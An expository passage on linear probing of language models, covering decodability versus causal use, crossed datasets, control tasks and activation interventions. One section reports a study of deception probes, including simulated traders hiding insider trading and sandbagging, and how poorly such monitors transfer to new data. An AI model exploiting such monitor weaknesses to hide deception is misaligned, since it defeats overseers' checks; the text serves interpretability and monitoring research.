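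A decodable combination may also have little effect on the model's output. Palit and colleagues identified some internal components that contributed only to a probe's score and others that contributed only to the next token. Disabling the components that contributed to the token changed it in 92% to 100% of cases and left the probe's score almost unchanged.

No published experiment has tested arbitrary exclusive ors across the large language models of 2025 and 2026, so we don't know how common the effect is in them. Until someone runs that experiment, a perfect score on the fish and the hamster is evidence only that the combination of animal and place is linearly decodable. The probe would get the same score whether the model represented danger, represented only that an animal is out of its usual surroundings, or processed the word "path" slightly differently because of the word "fish". Adding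 more animals and places does not remove the problem unless the experimenter tests the probe on combinations it did not see in training, because a probe with thousands of weights can separate 16 average vectors in almost any pattern.

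## What more is needed to say that the model represents the state

If a probe gets the fish and the hamster right on a dataset where both controls and the additive baseline are at chance, then the combination of animal and place is decodable. People who say that a model "represents danger" usually mean more than that, but they don't always say what. As Belinkov notes, papers on probing often use words like "readable" and "usable" without defining them. The table separates three possible claims.

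| Claim | What it means for the animals | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| The state is decodable | A probe can predict danger from the activations for new sentences of the same kind | Held-out accuracy, compared with the controls |
| The model encodes the state in a shared form | Danger changes the activations in the same direction for a fish and for a hamster | Training on some cases and testing on others |
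| The model uses the state | The model's answers about the animal depend on this encoding | Changing the activations and observing the answers |

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long debated what makes an internal state a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their ideas into three criteria for language models:

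- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

A successful probe is evidence only that the activations carry information about the state. The probe's expected loss on new texts is at least the uncertainty about the state that remains once the activations are known. So if two states are equally common and a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the state.

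The entity-only and context-only controls also test only the information criterion. They matter because this criterion is easy to satisfy. In the dataset where 80% of the fish are in danger, activations that encode only the animal's name satisfy it. Harding wants to exclude coincidental correlations, and treats a probe's success on an unseen test set as evidence that the correlation is not coincidental. But a test set drawn from the same collection has the same correlations, so the controls are still needed.

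Misrepresentation matters because people also want to explain a model's mistakes. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the activations can indicate the wrong part of speech and the rest of the model then uses that information. A model might also advise rescuing a fish from a pond. If its activations indicate that the fish is in danger, the model has misrepresented the state, but if they indicate that the fish is safe, the mistake probably came later, when the model failed to use what it had encoded.

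*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria are relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It also drops misrepresentation as a criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) drops it too, considering it redundant, and proposes four criteria for beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity requires the model to encode truth in the same way across different subjects, which is close to the claim of a shared form. The dispute over misrepresentation matters little to an experimenter, because the sentences a model gets wrong are worth examining either way.

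### Training on fish and testing on hamsters

To test for a shared form, an experimenter can train a probe only on sentences about fish and test it only on sentences about hamsters. Danger and the path always go together in the fish sentences, so the probe could learn either one, but they never go together in the hamster sentences.

| Test sentence | Correct state | Probe that reads the place | Probe that reads danger | Probe that mixes both equally |
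|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamster on the dry path | Safe | In danger (wrong) | Safe | Undecided |
| Hamster in the pond | In danger | Safe (wrong) | In danger | Undecided |
| Accuracy | | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The earlier formula for the average activations, m + xα + yβ + xyγ, shows what decides the result. The vector β encodes the place, and γ encodes the combination that matches danger. For fish (x = 1), the path differs from the pond by 2(β + γ), so the probe learns the direction β + γ. For hamsters (x = −1), the path differs from the pond by 2(β − γ). If α, β and γ are perpendicular and sentences vary around their averages with a standard deviation of σ in every direction, following a normal distribution, the accuracy on hamsters is

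Φ((|γ|² − |β|²) / (σ√(|β|² + |γ|²)))

The accuracy is 50% when β and γ have the same length, and it approaches 0% as β becomes much longer than γ, or 100% as γ becomes much longer than β. Suppose γ is 2σ long and β is twice as long. A probe trained on all four combinations scores 97.7%, as before, but a probe trained only on fish scores 0.4% on hamsters.

Success on this test is therefore much more informative than failure. The training data deliberately contains a spurious correlation, since a context-only control on the fish sentences would score 100%, so a model may well encode danger and still fail because it encodes the place more strongly. A score near 50% is ambiguous too, because the probe may give every hamster the same answer. The AUROC among the hamsters helps, since adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change it.

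The test has three other versions: hamsters to fish, path to pond, and pond to path. In the last two, a probe that relies on the animal's name scores 0%. An experimenter who runs only the versions that switch animals could miss such a probe.

### Cross-condition generalisation in monkeys

Neuroscientists use the same kind of test. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) average its results over all ways of choosing the training and test conditions, and call this average "cross-condition generalization performance". They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that had learned when to release a button after seeing one of four images. The correct responses and the rewards followed one of two sets of rules, which switched without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of a hidden state, the current set of rules.

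Shortly after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder could read the current rules from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy. But cross-condition generalisation was at chance, meaning that a decoder trained on some images and outcomes did not work on the others.

Bernardi and colleagues also decoded many meaningless variables. Four images under two sets of rules give eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Nearly all 35 groupings were decodable in every brain area they studied, though only three had an obvious meaning: the rules, the reward and the correct action. They found the same in a small neural network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 by whether they were odd or even and whether they were above 4. Probes on its last hidden layer were almost perfect for all 35 groupings of the digits, but they generalised significantly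 better than chance only for the two groupings the network was trained on. The researchers knew which variables this network needed, and could identify them with the transfer test but not with ordinary accuracy.

Just before an image appeared, cross-condition generalisation for the rules was 0.07 to 0.11 lower on trials that the monkeys got wrong, while ordinary decoding did not change significantly. This suggests that the shared form matters for behaviour, but a correlation does not prove that the brain uses it.

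Scores far below 50% occur in real data too. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a decoder trained to classify a person's own position on a screen as left or right. It scored 73% for the position of the prey the person had chosen and 32% for the prey they had not chosen. The low score means the decoder's direction was partly reversed for the unchosen prey, as with a probe trained on fish that gets hamsters wrong.

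A shared representation can also develop during learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* trained a decoder to distinguish two contexts marked by blue and green, then tested it on pink and khaki. By the end of learning, the decoder generalised to the new colours.

### Holding out animals, places and kinds of danger

A less severe test keeps the places balanced and splits the data by entity, as before. For example, the experimenter can train the probe on the carp and the hamster and test it on the goldfish and the gerbil. The experimenter can also hold out places, by training only on the pond and the path and testing only on the lake and the lawn, so that no test animal or place appears in the training data.

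The test set can also hold out combinations of words while every word stays in the training set. Suppose the test set contains the carp and the hamster in the pond and on the path, and the training set contains the other 12 cells. Each animal and each place is still dangerous in half of its training cells, and an additive classifier still scores 50%. A probe that has memorised each combination has no basis for classifying the new ones.

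These tests can show that a probe has learned more than a list of combinations, but they can't show that it detects danger. In the table, every animal in danger is also out of its usual surroundings, so a probe that detects unusual surroundings would pass every test. To separate the two, the test set needs another kind of danger, such as predators. A mouse is in danger beside a cat and safe beside a robin, while a worm is in danger beside a robin and safe beside a cat, and all four animals could be in an ordinary garden. If a probe trained on ponds and paths also works on sentences about these pairs, unusual surroundings can't explain its success.

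### Deception probes outside their training data

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested whether a probe for deception, a state that people want to monitor, transfers to new datasets. They trained the probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in role-play scenarios, then tested it on three other datasets. Two involve a simulated stock trader who may hide insider trading, and one involves sandbagging. For comparison, they also trained probes on each test dataset and tested them on held-out examples. The table gives the AUROCs.

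| Test dataset | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The activations separated honest from deceptive answers in every dataset, but the role-play probe learned a direction that worked poorly on two of them. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset may overstate how much the role-play probe missed, since they could also use shortcuts specific to that dataset.

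Yoo and Skapars then looked for a better direction within the role-play data. They took its 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and searched for a small set that transferred well. Probes trained on role-play with 8 to 15 of these components did nearly as well as the probes trained on the test dataset, reaching about 0.93 on the insider trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. But the search used labelled examples from the test datasets, so it shows only that suitable directions exist. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

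A team that wants to monitor a new kind of deception has no labelled examples of it for choosing components, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the texts where its value was highest and lowest, and rate how well the component would generalise. A probe that used the 19 best-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. They tested one layer of one model and did not check whether changing these components affects the model's behaviour.

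### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also succeed because it can learn almost any labelling, even one that corresponds to nothing in the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "run" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn this task only by memorising the tag for each word. The paper defines selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

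The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo. The restricted probes have to pass the activation through only ten dimensions.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, restricted | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes do equally well on the real task, but the unrestricted neural network can memorise nearly everything. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right, so using a linear probe doesn't prevent memorisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training to limit overfitting, did not reliably help the neural networks.

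Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) object to the assumption that only the probe can solve a control task. If that were true, the probe's performance on the task wouldn't depend on which activations it receives. They tested this on GPT-2, an early language model, by randomising its weights. The table gives the results for a linear probe.

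| Model | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 38.8% | 35.8% | 3.1 |

Control accuracy fell by 13 points, so it depends on the model as well as the probe. A low control score can mean that the probe is bad at memorising or that the activations make words hard to identify. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing models or layers.

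Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words better than properties of sentences. Giving each animal a random label would not be a fair control for danger, for instance, because the probe could learn it from the name alone. In a crossed dataset, the control label should also depend on the combination of animal and place. The following version is a suggestion based on Hewitt and Liang's idea, not an established method. Each cell gets an arbitrary label, A or B:

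| | In the pond | In the lake | On the path | On the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carp | A | B | A | B |
| Goldfish | B | A | B | A |
| Hamster | A | B | A | B |
| Gerbil | B | A | B | A |

As with danger, every animal and every place has each label twice, so both controls are at chance and an additive classifier fails. The labels match danger in exactly half of the 16 cells, so detecting danger doesn't help predict them either. Of the 90 ways to balance the rows and columns like this, 56 match danger in half of the cells. Swapping A and B doesn't create a new task, so the experimenter has 28 control tasks to compare with danger.

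If the probe scores 98% on danger and about 97% on the control tasks, it can separate the 16 combinations in almost any way, so the 98% is not evidence that the model encodes danger specially. If it averages 70% on the control tasks, danger is easier to read than an arbitrary grouping of the combinations. The objection about control accuracy matters less here, because the danger and control tasks use the same activations and the same kind of probe. With only two animals and two places, this control is impossible, because the only balanced groupings are by animal, by place and by danger.

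### Models encode things they do not need

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, says that early probing research produced a "rich catalogue" of information in activations. This doesn't show that the models used the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by training networks on data in which a property could not help with the task.

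They selected from MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, only the pairs of premise and hypothesis whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Tense was therefore the same in every pair and could not help a network predict the label. They made two more datasets the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. After training networks on each dataset, they trained probes for the property that had been held constant. The table gives the results for a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. The middle column is for a network trained on equally many ordinary pairs, for comparison.

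| Property | Varies in the network's training data | Constant in the network's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject is singular or plural | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object is singular or plural | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property was useful to the network. Chance accuracy is 50%. The probes were tested on words that did not occur in their training data, so memorised words cannot explain the result.

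Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a network on all of MultiNLI from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In artificial data, the networks even encoded properties that varied at random and had nothing to do with the task. The study used small neural networks as probes and did not test transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but it shows that a model need not use a property that a probe can decode.

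### Changing the activations

To test whether a model uses a state, an experimenter has to change the activations and observe the output. One way is to push an activation along the probe's direction w by an amount c:

h′ = h + c · w / |w|

Another way is to remove the part of the activation that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w

After the original probe's direction is removed, that probe gives every sentence the same score, but a new probe may still decode the state along another direction. Experimenters can train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until new probes do no better than chance. This method is called iterative null-space projection.

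Harding requires something similar for the use criterion. The intervention has to increase the uncertainty of every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way the model itself reads the information. If a is the intervention and H is the uncertainty of a probe's prediction, this means that

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every such probe g. The intervention should also leave other information unchanged, which is harder. Suppose BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children [blank] at us" with "wave" or "waves". Removing the information about which nouns are singular should make the two verbs about equally likely. But if the intervention also damages the information about which noun is the subject, the result would be hard to interpret.

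A crossed dataset makes these experiments easier to interpret. An experimenter can add the probe's direction to the activations and ask the model whether the animal needs help. If the direction encodes danger, the answer should move towards "yes" for both the fish in the pond and the hamster on the path, and the model's answer about where the animal is should not change. If the direction encodes the path, the answer about help should move towards "yes" for the fish but towards "no" for the hamster. Random directions of the same length should have little effect.

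The experimenter should also ask whether the animal is safe, so that "no" indicates danger. Otherwise, a direction that only makes the word "yes" more likely would look like one that represents danger. Kim and Schuster similarly object that the transplanted beaker activations may carry only a trace of the word "drain".

### Perfect detection with little control

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) studied questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Gemma 2-2B-it, a small language model, made up answers to about 70% of them. Yet from the fifth layer onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated these questions from questions about real things (AUROC 1.000).

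Galeone and colleagues then tried to use this information to stop the model from inventing answers. They calculated the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question and added it to the model's activations. This difference also separated the two kinds perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. Removing a detection direction had almost no effect on the model's next-word prediction. A direction made from the model's output weights for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", worked better and reduced invented answers to about 40%.

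The result was very different for output format. The model always put JSON, a common data format, inside a code block. Galeone and colleagues built a direction from the output weights for the opening character of plain JSON and for the marker that opens a code block. This direction distinguished the two formats and, when added to the last layers, removed the code block every time. None of 100 random directions did. But adding the direction directly raises the probability of one opening symbol over the other, so the experiment shows more about control over the output than about how the model represents format.

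The result for invented things also needs careful interpretation, because their names were deliberately easy to recognise. The length of the name's initial word vector alone classified 83% of the questions correctly, so an entity-only control would probably score well above chance. Galeone and colleagues reply that a single attention head also distinguished obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly. Invented spelling is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but word rarity could still contribute, since obscure names are also rarer words.

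Removing one direction is also a weak test of whether the model uses the information. Two of the directions that detected invented things almost perfectly were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11. Removing either would leave most of the other in place, and the model might still use the information along a different direction, so the experiment does not meet Harding's condition.

### What a failed intervention shows

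If an intervention has no effect, this shows only that changing this direction, at this layer and token and by this amount, does not change this output. The model may still have the state and use it for other tasks, or use a different direction from the one the probe found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives an example. It splits a truth probe into features with a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Disabling the features most aligned with the probe's weights rarely reversed the model's true-or-false behaviour. Disabling features chosen for both their alignment and their activity reversed it in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often.

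The result of an intervention can also depend on the layer and token chosen. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects, replacing their activations with those from other images. At the middle layers, replacing the activations for the image regions that contained the objects changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count. At the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for those regions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. Intervening only where the probe was most accurate would have missed the activations that affected the answer.

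A null result means more if a similar intervention works on something else in the same model. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could decode three properties of a sequence of nested brackets: how deeply the brackets are nested, the distance between them in the nesting structure, and which bracket has to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, whereas blocking the model's attention to the bracket that had to close next made it fail. The comparison is imperfect, though, because blocking attention is a different intervention from removing a direction.

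In the animal example, the experimenter could first push the activations along a direction for the place and ask where the fish is. If the answer doesn't change from the pond to the path, the method is probably too weak or acts at the wrong layer or token. In that case, a failure to change the answer about danger is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use that state.
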